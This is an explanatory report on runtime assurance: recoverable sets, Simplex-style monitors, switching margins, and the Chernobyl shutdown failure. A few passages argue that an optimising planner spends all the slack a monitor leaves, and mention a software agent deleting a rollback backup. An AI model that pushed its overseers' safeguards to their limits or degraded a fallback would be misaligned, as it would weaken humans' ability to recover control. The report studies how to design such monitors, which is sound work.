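# Erosion of the recoverable set: how approved actions can exhaust a safe fallback's options

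## Safe states, recoverable states and the fallback

The recoverable set of a controlled system is the set of states from which a trusted fallback could take over and keep the system safe from then on. The idea comes from control engineering, where designers often want to use a component that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle, without relying on it for safety. A common solution is to let the unverified component act only while a simpler, better understood fallback could still take over safely. But a series of actions that each look acceptable can move the system out of the recoverable set, where the fallback can no longer keep it safe, or so close to the edge that a small error pushes it out.

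The planner is the untrusted component that proposes actions. The fallback is the trusted controller, procedure or person that can take over. At each step, a monitor determines whether the planner may act or the fallback takes over. It does this using the system's state, which consists of all the quantities that affect what can happen next. For a car, these include position and speed; for a battery-powered aircraft, they also include the remaining charge. Every action changes the state, and so changes what the fallback can do if it takes over.

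*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the planner was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was calling "two recover" over the radio for the third time when an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The fallback consisted of that one fixed manoeuvre. At the dive's average descent rate of over 900 feet a second, the aircraft would have hit the ground if the manoeuvre had begun about three seconds later.

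Much of the appeal of this arrangement is that the safety argument does not depend on the planner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned policy as the planner and assumes a simple linear controller as the fallback. The safety proof relies on the fallback and an analysis of the model's uncertainty, and it holds for any learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers can therefore change the planner without verifying everything again, but add that designers still need some confidence in the planner.

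### Safe and already lost

The safe set contains the states that break no safety requirement at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The safe set includes every state with that much separation, even one in which the wingman is just over 30 metres away and closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time to keep that distance.

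Their other example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing, so it is in the safe set, and it will remain there for about 14 thousandths of a second. Whether it can stop depends on its speed v, its distance d from the wall and its strongest braking a. It can stop only if

d ≥ v² / (2a).

With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs about 125 metres to stop. If it is closer to the wall than that, it has not crashed, so its state is still safe, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the region of unavoidable collision reach four times as far from the wall. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook treatment of the subject, shows the same quadratic growth. Roboticists call a state in this region an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable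 collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows.

A collision can become unavoidable before it happens, because an action has only limited influence on what comes next. A machine without momentum can stop dead wherever it is, so a collision is inevitable only once it has reached the obstacle. Being trapped does not make a collision inevitable. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. The car can stop and stay there forever without colliding. A fallback that leaves it there has served its purpose, even though the car cannot complete its journey.

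### The recoverable set of a given fallback

Defining which states a fallback can still rescue requires defining where the rescue ends. It ends in the terminal set, S₀, a part of the safe set in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a ground vehicle stopped in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft circling clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

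Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, then define the recoverable set as follows. Take a safe set C, a terminal set S₀ inside it, a length of time T, and a policy π, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. The recoverable set consists of the states from which π keeps the system inside C for the whole of the time T and has it in S₀ when T is up. In symbols:

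R^π(T; S₀) = { x₀ ∈ C : φ_t^π(x₀) ∈ C for all t in [0, T], and φ_T^π(x₀) ∈ S₀ }.

The expression φ_t^π(x₀) stands for the state that the system reaches after time t if it starts at x₀ and π acts throughout.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the one about the journey, an aircraft would count as recoverable even if its route back led through a mountain. The car would count as recoverable whenever T ran out before it reached the wall if there were no condition on the end point. Kim and colleagues also require a fallback policy to keep the system in S₀ once it is there, and to be able to bring it in from at least the states immediately around S₀. Because of the first requirement, a monitor needs to simulate the fallback for only T seconds. If the system is in S₀ at the end of that time, the fallback can keep it there indefinitely.

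A recoverable set is defined for a particular fallback and a particular T. When T is zero, it is just the terminal set. A longer T enlarges it because the fallback has more time to reach the terminal set. The choice of fallback matters as much, as *OcclusionCBF* (2026) notes when using the same definition. With the same car, road and wall, a fallback that brakes at half the available strength needs twice the distance to stop. The recoverable set then loses a wide band of states from which an emergency stop would have saved the car.

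Sources use different terms for these sets. Hobbs and colleagues use "constraint set" for the states that are safe at present, and "safe set" for the smaller set of states from which the system will stay safe under a given controller. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the terms "admissible" and "recoverable". Unlike Hobbs and colleagues' "safe set", "safe" in the rest of this report refers only to the present moment.

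### A drone and its battery

Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies over open water in still air. It cannot hover and can land only at its base. It starts there with 100 units of charge and uses 2 units per kilometre. Its charge must never fall below 10 units while it is away from base. The fallback is to turn round and fly straight home.

Two numbers make up the state: the charge c and the distance d from base in kilometres. In the air, the drone is in the safe set as long as c is at least 10. The terminal set is the base, where it can land and recharge. A flight home from distance d uses 2d units, and at least 10 must remain on arrival. The state is therefore recoverable when

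c ≥ 2d + 10.

Slack is the amount by which the charge exceeds this requirement:

slack = c − (2d + 10).

Slack measures how far the present state is inside the recoverable set. At the start d is zero, and the slack is 100 − 10 = 90 units of charge. For the car in front of the wall, slack would be measured in metres.

If the drone is 30 kilometres out with 40 units left, it has four times the permitted minimum, so a monitor that checked only the safe set would not flag it. But the flight home requires 70 units, so the slack is −30. If the fallback takes over here, the charge reaches the limit of 10 units while the drone is still 15 kilometres from base, and the battery is empty 5 kilometres later. At a distance of 12 kilometres, 40 units would have been enough, with 6 to spare.

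A rule based on charge alone cannot distinguish these two states. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual page for a widely used drone autopilot, describes both a battery-level failsafe and a "distance-aware" one. The second compares the estimated remaining flight time with the time needed to return, including climb, descent and landing, and sends the drone home when the remaining time falls to the time needed. Pilots call that point "bingo fuel". In effect, PX4 measures slack in minutes and adds a safety margin to the return time.

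Battery charge is one example of a resource that runs down and that the system can renew only in certain places. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) covers such resources in general. It requires the fallback to follow a path that stays in territory known to be safe, keeps within the budget throughout, and ends in a region where the resource is renewed. In the paper's simulation, a fixed-wing aircraft flies without satellite navigation, and the budget limits its uncertainty about its own position, which builds up in flight and resets at visual landmarks. An aircraft that has flown too far from the last landmark is in the same situation as the drone at 30 kilometres, even though nothing looks wrong.

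The drone example also shows that whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback. At 20 kilometres with 60 units, the straight flight home requires 50, leaving a slack of 10. If the fallback instead has to follow a prescribed corridor that is 50% longer, the requirement rises to 70, and the same drone with the same charge is outside the recoverable set.

### The viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one way of acting keeps the system in the safe set forever. The concept comes from viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out the theory in a 1991 book and again in lecture notes, *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (1999).

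The kernel contains the recoverable set of every fallback, because each fallback is one of the possible ways of acting. From a state outside the kernel, no way of acting keeps the system within the acceptable range. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) shows this for a lake beside a farm, where even the most severe controls cannot keep the two within that range from such a state. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) states the idea for decisions taken in steps. At each step, the manager must have a choice that keeps the system acceptable and leaves another such choice for the next step.

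For the drone over open water, the viability kernel and the recoverable set are the same, because no route to safety uses less energy than flying straight home. They differ if there is a second place to land. Suppose the drone is again 30 kilometres out with 40 units, and a platform with a charger is 8 kilometres away. The drone could reach the platform with 24 units left, so the state is inside the viability kernel, but it is outside the recoverable set because the fallback only flies to base. The planner might well head for the platform, but the arrangement was meant to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the planner. The monitor therefore has to test against the recoverable set of the fallback it actually has.

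### Approving actions one at a time

A per-step check approves actions one at a time, testing each from the system's current state before it runs, without judging the longer plan it belongs to. In the Simplex architecture, a control design that pairs an unverified controller with a verified one, the monitor evaluates each action the planner proposes and decides whether to switch to the fallback. Kim and colleagues describe a version that follows directly from their definition. At each update, the monitor simulates the planner for one interval and the fallback after that. If the combined path stays in the safe set and ends in the terminal set, the planner may act for that interval. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

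The monitor has to check the state that would follow the action. At 10 kilometres, the drone needs 30 units of charge to fly home. If it has 31, its state is recoverable, and a monitor that tested only the current state would let it fly another kilometre out. The drone would then have 29 units at 11 kilometres, where the flight home requires 32. The monitor should instead calculate the charge c′ and distance d′ that the action would produce, and approve the action only if c′ ≥ 2d′ + 10.

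If the system starts in a recoverable state and every approved action passes this test, the fallback is available at every step. This follows by induction, because each approval establishes that the fallback will work from the next state. If the next proposal fails the test, the monitor can hand over to the fallback at once. Cherenson and colleagues prove their guarantee in the same way. When the monitor finds no new path that meets all the conditions, the aircraft continues on the last path that did, which already ends in a renewal region.

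The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model used in the simulation. If a headwind raises consumption on the way home to 3 units per kilometre, the drone at 20 kilometres with 60 units has a slack of −10, not the +10 the monitor computed. Even with a perfect model, the check returns only pass or fail. It passes an action that leaves no slack just as it passes one that leaves 80 units, and it does not track how much slack earlier approvals have already used.

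## How approved actions use up the recoverable set

Suppose the drone flies straight out from its base in legs of 1 kilometre, and the monitor approves each leg separately. A leg spends 2 units of charge. It also puts the drone 1 kilometre further from home, so the flight back needs 2 units more. Each leg therefore takes 4 units off the slack, and after n legs

slack = 90 − 4n.

| Legs flown | Charge | Charge needed to return | Slack |
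|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 22 | 56 | 54 | 2 |
| 23 | 54 | 56 | −2 |

After 23 legs the drone has left the recoverable set. If the fallback takes over at that point, the charge reaches the 10-unit limit while the drone is still 1 kilometre from base.

A monitor that only requires the charge to stay above 50 approves all 23 legs, and would approve a 24th. The 23rd leg is the same length as the first and uses the same charge and slack, so a limit on how much any one leg may use would also let it through. The test c′ ≥ 2d′ + 10, applied to the state after the leg, approves the 22nd leg and rejects the 23rd.

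A stricter charge limit of 56 units would also have stopped the drone in time. But it would send home a drone that had used 44 units circling 2 kilometres from base, where its slack is still 42.

Flying a kilometre back towards base uses 2 units and lowers the requirement by 2, so the slack does not change. Only recharging increases it. If the drone flies 5 kilometres out and back without recharging, it starts again from base with a slack of 70 and can fly only 17 legs outward instead of 22.

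### When the fallback grows weaker

During those 23 legs, the recoverable set stayed the same and the drone moved towards the set's edge. Slack can also fall while the drone stays where it is, if the fallback weakens and the recoverable set shrinks.

A headwind that raises consumption on the way home to 3 units per kilometre has this effect. At 18 kilometres with 64 units of charge, it cuts the drone's slack from 18 units to zero, although the charge and position have not changed.

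The equation for a system under its fallback shows where such losses can enter. *OcclusionCBF* writes it as

f_b(x) = f(x) + g(x)π_b(x).

Here f describes how the state changes without any control, g describes the effect of the controls, and π_b(x) is the fallback's command in state x. A headwind changes f. A jammed rudder or a wet road changes g, so the same command achieves less and the fallback has lost authority. If the drone loses its satellite position, the fallback lacks information it needs to choose a command. A delay in handing over can also leave the fallback with less time. A car at 100 miles per hour covers about 45 metres in each second before the brakes come on. The safe set may also shrink, for instance when another vehicle moves into the escape route. *OcclusionCBF*, which concerns moving obstacles hidden from view, treats a safe set that never changes as a special case.

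Some of these losses have outside causes, such as wind. The planner can cause others through actions that each look harmless. A series of steep climbs may overheat the battery, and a software agent may delete the backup needed for a rollback during routine cleanup.

Moving outward also increases the slack the drone loses if its fallback weakens. If the return flight uses k units per kilometre, a drone d kilometres out needs kd + 10 units to return. A headwind that raises k by 1 therefore removes d units of slack, which is 5 units at 5 kilometres and 22 units at 22 kilometres.

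Designers can bring both forms of erosion under one test by adding the fallback's condition to the state. For the drone, the state becomes three numbers, (c, d, k), and the recoverable set becomes all the states with c ≥ kd + 10. This larger set does not change when the wind rises. The wind moves the state from (64, 18, 2), which is well inside, to (64, 18, 3), which is on the edge. More generally, let θ stand for the fallback's condition and R_θ for the recoverable set when the fallback is in that condition. The enlarged set is

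R* = { (x, θ) : x ∈ R_θ }.

The shrinking of the recoverable set is now represented as a change in the state, so the monitor can refuse an action that damages the fallback even if it leaves the drone's charge and position unchanged. The monitor needs a model of how θ changes, including during the rescue. If the wind may strengthen further while the drone flies home, a test that holds k at its present value can approve a leg from which the drone will not get back.

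A monitor whose state omits k has the same inputs, 64 units and 18 kilometres, before and after the wind rises, so it must give the same verdict both times. One more leg would leave the drone with 62 units at 19 kilometres, which is a slack of 14 in still air and −5 in the wind. If the monitor assumes still air, it approves a leg that takes the drone out of the recoverable set, and further computation on the same inputs cannot reveal the mistake.

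It can assume the worst and require c ≥ 3d + 10 at all times. The drone is then safe in either wind, but can fly only 18 legs outward on a calm day. This works only for weaknesses the designers thought of and put a limit on.

The same problem affects monitors that measure slack continuously. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) appears to offer such a measure. Its monitor tracks a "recovery energy" based on the distance between trajectories and uses the gradient of that energy to determine when to switch. This can reveal gradual erosion that a pass-or-fail test cannot. But designers compute the underlying metric offline. If the brakes later wear out and the state has no term for their condition, the energy for a given position and speed would stay the same, even though the fallback could do less.

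### Why an optimising planner tends to spend slack

A planner could simply stay close to base, where none of this would matter much. There is a general argument that a capable one often will not:

1. Slack is costly to keep, because the planner can do better at its task by giving some up.
2. The planner's objective gives it no credit for slack.
3. The planner searches well enough to find the better plans.
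4. Nothing limits how much slack it spends except the monitor's constraint.
5. So the plan it chooses will lie on or near the edge of the recoverable set.

Suppose the drone photographs a coastline and the planner earns 1 point for every kilometre it covers on the way out. Each of those kilometres uses 4 units of slack. A flight that turns round with 50 units left scores 10 points, and one that turns round with 2 units left scores 22. The planner chooses the longer flight because it scores higher, even if it has no goal of defeating the monitor.

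The mathematics of constrained optimisation gives this a precise form. Let the planner maximise an objective J(x) subject to s(x) ≥ 0, where s is slack. Under mild conditions, the best plan comes with a number λ ≥ 0 such that

∇J + λ∇s = 0 and λs = 0.

λ is the gain in the objective from having one more unit of slack to use. In the second equation, known as complementary slackness, the product of λ and the slack is zero, so the best plan can leave slack unused only if λ is zero, meaning that using a little more would gain nothing. For the drone, J = d and s = 90 − 4d, so λ is a quarter of a point per unit. Because λ is greater than zero, the best plan uses all the slack, which runs out at 22.5 kilometres. If the planner can only add whole legs, it stops at 22.

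Small errors in the monitor's model then become important. At 22 kilometres with 56 units, the slack becomes negative if the return flight uses 5% more units than the model predicts. At 5 kilometres with 90 units, the flight could use eight times the predicted amount before that happened. An optimiser therefore takes the system to the places where the check has the least room for error. The problem is worse for anything that the fallback needs but the monitor's state omits, because no constraint stops the optimiser from using it up.

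Keeping slack doesn't always make the result worse. If the drone has to photograph a single lighthouse 8 kilometres away, flying further doesn't help, so the best plan leaves a slack of 58 and λ is zero. The conclusion therefore holds only for tasks in which using more of the slack improves the result, which include most tasks where it helps to go further, faster or with a heavier load.

A planner's objective may also favour keeping slack. Suppose a takeover ends the mission and deducts 30 points, and the 22nd leg raises the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points. The leg then earns 1 point but loses 1.5 on average through the added risk, so the planner turns back earlier. Designers can encourage this by penalising takeovers or rewarding slack directly. Such a planner is an exception to the argument, and one that accepts a good enough plan would be another. But if the system keeps its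 slack only because of the planner's objective, its safety again depends partly on the planner.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The accident at Chernobyl shows both forms of erosion in a system run by people. The fallback was an emergency shutdown, which drives the control rods into the reactor core to absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) first account, in 1986, strongly emphasized the operators' violations. Its 1992 revision, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), emphasizes the reactor's design much more and includes the report of a Soviet commission that reconstructed the events from the plant's records.

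The crew of unit 4 was preparing to test whether a turbine could still power the cooling pumps as it slowed down after a loss of outside electricity. The quantity closest to slack was the operating reactivity margin. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. The margin is the reactivity that pulling out every control rod would add, expressed as a number of standard rods.

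Reducing a reactor's power lets xenon-135, a strong absorber of neutrons, build up in the core. To keep the reactor running, the crew has to compensate by withdrawing rods, and each withdrawal lowers the margin. The operating procedures required the chief engineer's authorisation below 26 rods and an immediate shutdown at 15. The commission's chronology gives these values:

| Time | Margin (rods) | What the procedures required |
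|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 31 | Nothing further |
| 25 April, 07:10 | 13.2 | Immediate shutdown |
| 25 April, 15:20 | 16.8 | Chief engineer's authorisation |
| 25 April, 23:10 | 26 | Nothing further |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 8 | Immediate shutdown |

The value of 13.2 is disputed because the computer program left out 12 rods that belonged to the automatic regulators. According to an article in the trade journal NEI Magazine, counting 12 partly inserted rods brings the margin to at least 15. The commission knew about the program's fault but still considered the morning's operation a violation.

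The margin had partly recovered by the evening, but the crew lost it again after midnight. At 00:28, while the crew was switching from one automatic control system to another, the reactor's thermal power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. The commission could not establish why. The test programme called for 700 megawatts. The crew withdrew more rods to raise the power and had reached only 200 megawatts by about 01:00, but they went ahead with the test.

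#### What the rules allowed

Several of the steps that led to this state broke no operating rule. No document set a minimum power for the reactor, so running it at 200 megawatts was allowed, although it departed from the test programme. No document forbade running all eight main pumps at once. The procedures also allowed the crew to disable the automatic shutdown that would have followed the loss of both turbines.

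Other steps did break the rules. The crew ran the reactor with too small a margin, let the flow through some pumps exceed its limit, and failed to reset a protection level for the water in the steam drums. The crew had disconnected the emergency cooling system. The IAEA's advisory group considered this permissible because the chief engineer had authorised it, but the commission called it a violation. Both concluded that it did not affect the course of the accident.

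It is unclear whether the crew was allowed to raise the power again after it collapsed. The procedures required a margin of at least 30 rods before a restart if the collapse counted as a short shutdown, but let the crew raise the power if it counted as a partial reduction. The classification depended on whether "zero power" meant thermal power or neutron power, which the procedures did not specify.

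Following the rules would not always have been enough. The commission describes a reactor at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods. An automatic system then cuts the power to between 200 and 300 megawatts. About an hour later, the margin could fall below 15 rods without any action by the crew. The procedures would then require a shutdown, which the commission believed could cause a similar accident.

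#### What the operators knew

The control room had no instrument that showed the margin directly. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it from some 4,000 inputs. Otherwise, an operator had to read the rod positions and add up their effects by hand. No alarm sounded when the margin was low, and the automatic protection system did not use it. The figure of eight rods comes from a calculation made at another power station after the accident so, as a timeline in NEI Magazine points out, the operators would not have known it at the time. But the IAEA's group thought they probably knew the margin was falling.

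Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere also understood the limit as a way of keeping power evenly distributed across the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The designers had evidence of this from tests in late 1983, at the Ignalina plant and at Chernobyl unit 4, which showed that inserting the rods could at first add reactivity. The chief design organisation proposed that crews should fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods, but the proposal never reached the operating procedures. Even that rule would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

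#### Why the shutdown added reactivity

Each of the rods concerned had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and reactivity there rose because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. Meanwhile, the absorbing part was only entering the top of the core. Because the upper and lower halves of the core were running almost independently, a reduction at the top did little to offset the increase at the bottom. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

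The initial effect of a shutdown on reactivity therefore depended on how many rods were already partly in. In calculations that the commission cites, a shutdown from a margin of about 30 rods reduced reactivity strongly. From about 15, the reduction over the first six seconds was much weaker, and from 7, the shutdown increased reactivity for the first eight seconds. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, also found that the shutdown added reactivity. The size of the effect hardly varied with the exact power distribution, as long as the middle of the core was less active than the ends.

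Withdrawing rods also strengthened a feedback in this type of reactor, in which boiling in the core tended to raise the power and the higher power caused more boiling. Each withdrawal thus made an emergency shutdown more likely to be needed and less able to work. In terms of the enlarged state, the rod positions described both the reactor and the condition of its fallback, but the crew watched the power and treated the rods as a means of controlling it.

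The test began at 01:23:04. For about half a minute, the recorded values stayed within the expected limits and required no intervention. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button; the commission could not determine why. Three seconds later, the instruments signalled that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts. Fuel channels ruptured within seconds.

The IAEA's group considered the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but wrote that the exact cause of the power surge may never be known. One Soviet institute confirmed by calculation that the rods distorted the distribution of power, but did not find the effect large enough to damage the fuel without some further cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, formerly the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, complained in NEI Magazine that the designers and the IAEA's experts "just keep piling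 onto" the margin. He had an obvious interest in the verdict, but the IAEA's group had doubts about the margin too. It was an incomplete measure of slack even when the operators knew its value, because the same total can describe different arrangements of rods, some of which leave the shutdown less effective than others.

The accident fits two premises of the argument about optimisers. Keeping more rods in the core would have meant giving up power that the test needed, and the crew had no reason to value those rods for the sake of the shutdown. The accident does not test the argument itself, because people were running the reactor.

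After the accident, the authorities raised the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30, and engineers added a display of the margin to the control room and redesigned the rods. A display might not have saved unit 4 if it had prompted a shutdown late in the night. The commission's tentative view was that any emergency shutdown from 00:30 onwards would have damaged the core. A monitor that detected the margin of eight rods at 01:22:30 and immediately handed control to the fallback would have inserted the same rods more than fifty minutes too late.

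## Switching margins: when a Simplex monitor must hand over control

A monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still work, allowing for the time the hand-over takes. Engineers have worked out how early this must happen mainly for the Simplex architecture. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrated it on a vapour deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Another early prototype balanced a rod on a moving cart. According to *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), developers could upload an untested controller without worrying that the rod would fall, because a proven controller took over if the rod strayed too far.

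*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the general arrangement. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program and checks whether its output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting.

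There may be no way to tell whether a controller's command is correct, but the monitor can predict the state it will lead to. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside the fallback's stability margin and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt".

Sha's example of a deployed system is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

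There is also a reliability argument for making the fallback simple. A set of lecture slides based on Sha's, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, models the probability that software runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose one program with the whole budget fails on average once in ten years. Its chance of surviving the first year is about 90%. If three teams share the budget and the system takes a majority vote of their programs, the chance falls to 83%, because each program gets a third of the effort. If the budget is instead split equally between the original program and a fallback a tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them works is 99.6%. These figures assume independent failures and a perfect monitor. The formula itself comes from postulates about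 software development, so the comparison illustrates the argument without measuring how reliable real systems are.

### A recoverable set in the shape of an ellipsoid

The earliest method for computing the monitor's test applies to linear systems, whose state x changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu,

where x′ is the rate of change, u is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. The fallback is also linear, u = Kx. *Verified Switched Control System Design* (2014), a set of slides that cites a 1999 report by Seto and Sha, describes the calculation. The designer looks for a matrix P with two properties. The quantity xᵀPx must keep falling while the fallback is in control, and every constraint must hold wherever xᵀPx is below 1.

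The states with xᵀPx < 1 form an ellipsoid. Because xᵀPx falls while the fallback is in control, the system cannot leave the ellipsoid if the fallback takes over inside it. The ellipsoid is therefore part of the fallback's recoverable set. Control engineers call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function, and it behaves like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction.

A computer can search for the largest such ellipsoid efficiently. Write Q for the inverse of P and Y for KQ, and scale each limit on the state to the form |aᵢᵀx| ≤ 1. The conditions then become

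AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0 and aᵢᵀQaᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,

where "≺ 0" means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. Limits on the command add conditions of the same kind. These are linear matrix inequalities, and standard solvers can find the Q that satisfies them and gives the ellipsoid the greatest volume. The fallback's gains follow from K = YQ⁻¹, so the same calculation designs the fallback and its recoverable set.

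Take a cart on a track, with position p in metres from the middle and velocity v in metres per second. It must stay within 2 metres of the middle, and its motor can accelerate it by at most 2.5 metres per second squared in either direction. Let the fallback's command be u = −p − v. A suitable Lyapunov function is

W = (3p² + 2pv + 2v²) / 10.

Under the fallback, W falls at a rate of (p² + v²)/5. As long as W is at most 1, the cart is within 2 metres of the middle and the fallback never demands more than 2.45 metres per second squared, which the motor can deliver. The monitor only has to calculate W and compare it with 1:

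| Position | Velocity | W | Inside the ellipsoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m/s outward | 0.7 | Yes |
| 1 m | 2 m/s outward | 1.5 | No |
| 1 m | 2 m/s inward | 0.7 | Yes |

The second and third states have the same position and speed, but in the second the cart is heading for the end of the track. Slack here is 1 − W.

The second state is recoverable, although the proof does not cover it because the fallback would demand 3 metres per second squared, more than the motor can give. If the motor runs at its limit until the demand drops, the cart stops about 1.81 metres from the middle and comes back. An ellipsoid usually leaves out some states that the fallback could rescue, so a monitor that uses one will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

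In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues point out that the matrix method is fast but works only for linear systems with linear fallbacks. They extend the idea to systems that jump between modes, such as a water tank whose pump switches on and off. They replace the ellipsoid with a barrier certificate, a function that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in the starting states, and cannot rise above zero while the fallback is in control. The fallback therefore cannot carry the system from a state where the function is negative to an unsafe one. The solver that finds these functions can make numerical errors, so Yang and colleagues check its answers with a separate theorem prover.

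More recently, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to a learned planner in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. The planner steers a delivery robot along a pavement 2 metres wide, with an established path-following controller as the fallback. They start with the fallback's region of attraction, the states from which it brings the robot back to its path, and remove those in which the robot is more than 1 metre off the path. But a robot 0.9 metres off and heading outward could still cross that limit before it returned. They therefore also require that the robot stay within the remaining region while the fallback is in control, and they estimate its greatest deviation from the path for many starting positions.

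### How wide the margin has to be

If the monitor checks the cart every tenth of a second, W may pass 1 between two checks, so the monitor has to hand over earlier. There are two main ways to calculate how much earlier.

One way to set the switching margin is to shrink the recoverable set by the greatest rate at which the state can approach the edge, multiplied by the time between checks. In their distributed Simplex design, Mehmood and colleagues call this a common technique. Inside the cart's ellipsoid, W can rise by at most about 3.5 a second, whatever the planner does. If checks are a tenth of a second apart, W can rise by about 0.35 between them, so the planner may stay in control only while W is at most 0.65. Under this rule, the monitor hands over control when the cart is 1 metre out and moving outward at 1 metre per second, because W is 0.7 there.

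Yang and colleagues instead compute every state the system could reach before the next check. The planner may continue only if none of the states along the way is unsafe and all the states at the end are recoverable. If the planner drives the cart outward at full power from that same state, W reaches only 0.96 after a tenth of a second, so the planner may continue. The first rule intervenes because it is based on the fastest rise in W possible anywhere in the ellipsoid.

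Mehmood and colleagues compromise by calculating the worst rate for the present state only. This takes little computation and gives a narrower margin, but the margin can be too narrow if the rate increases before the next check. Suppose the cart is 1 metre out and moving outward at 1.08 metres per second. W is 0.75 and can rise at 2.46 per second, so its predicted value at the next check is just below 1. But full power increases the rate during the interval, and W reaches 1.03. A safe rule has to use the greatest rate over the whole interval.

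Computing all reachable states avoids this error, but the calculation has to finish before the next check is due. For systems too large for this, Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the states into regions and preparing the answers in advance. The monitor then has to assume the worst state in each region, which widens the margin again.

#### A car that has to stop

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 50 metres ahead. Its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A monitor that ignores delay calculates 10 metres of slack and approves the proposed action.

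Now suppose the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act. If the monitor approves now, the fallback cannot start braking for another 0.8 seconds. The car covers 16 metres in that time at constant speed, so it needs 56 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle.

The planner may also speed up in the meantime. Let v be the present speed, a the greatest acceleration open to the planner, b the fallback's braking and τ the total delay. The distance required is

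D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b).

If the planner can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car covers 16.6 metres before the brakes act and is then travelling at 21.6 metres per second. It needs another 46.7 metres to stop, for a total of about 63 metres. A monitor that approved this acceleration 50 metres from the obstacle could therefore let the car hit it at 11.5 metres per second, even with the fallback braking at full strength.

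The switching margin is the difference between D and the 40 metres of pure braking. It depends on how often the monitor checks:

| Time between checks | Distance needed at constant speed | Distance needed if the planner may accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 66 m | 78.8 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 56 m | 63.3 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 48 m | 51.4 m |
| Continuous checking | 46 m | 48.5 m |

Checking faster narrows the margin but can't remove it, because the brakes still take 0.3 seconds to act. If the fallback is a person, the margin must also cover their reaction time.

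The monitor can do better if it has access to the planner's command, as Yang and colleagues assume. Suppose the planner proposes to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and this command stays in force until the fallback's brakes act. After 0.8 seconds the car has covered 15.4 metres and slowed to 18.4 metres per second. Including that distance, it needs 49.2 metres to stop, so the monitor can approve the command with the obstacle 50 metres away. A monitor that has to allow for any command would have taken control 13 metres earlier.

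#### Allowing for error

The margin must also cover measurement error. Crenshaw gives the example of a car on a test track that must stay at least 0.5 metres from the wall. The system's estimate of the car's position may be off by up to 0.25 metres, so the planner may drive only while the estimated distance to the wall is at least 0.75 metres.

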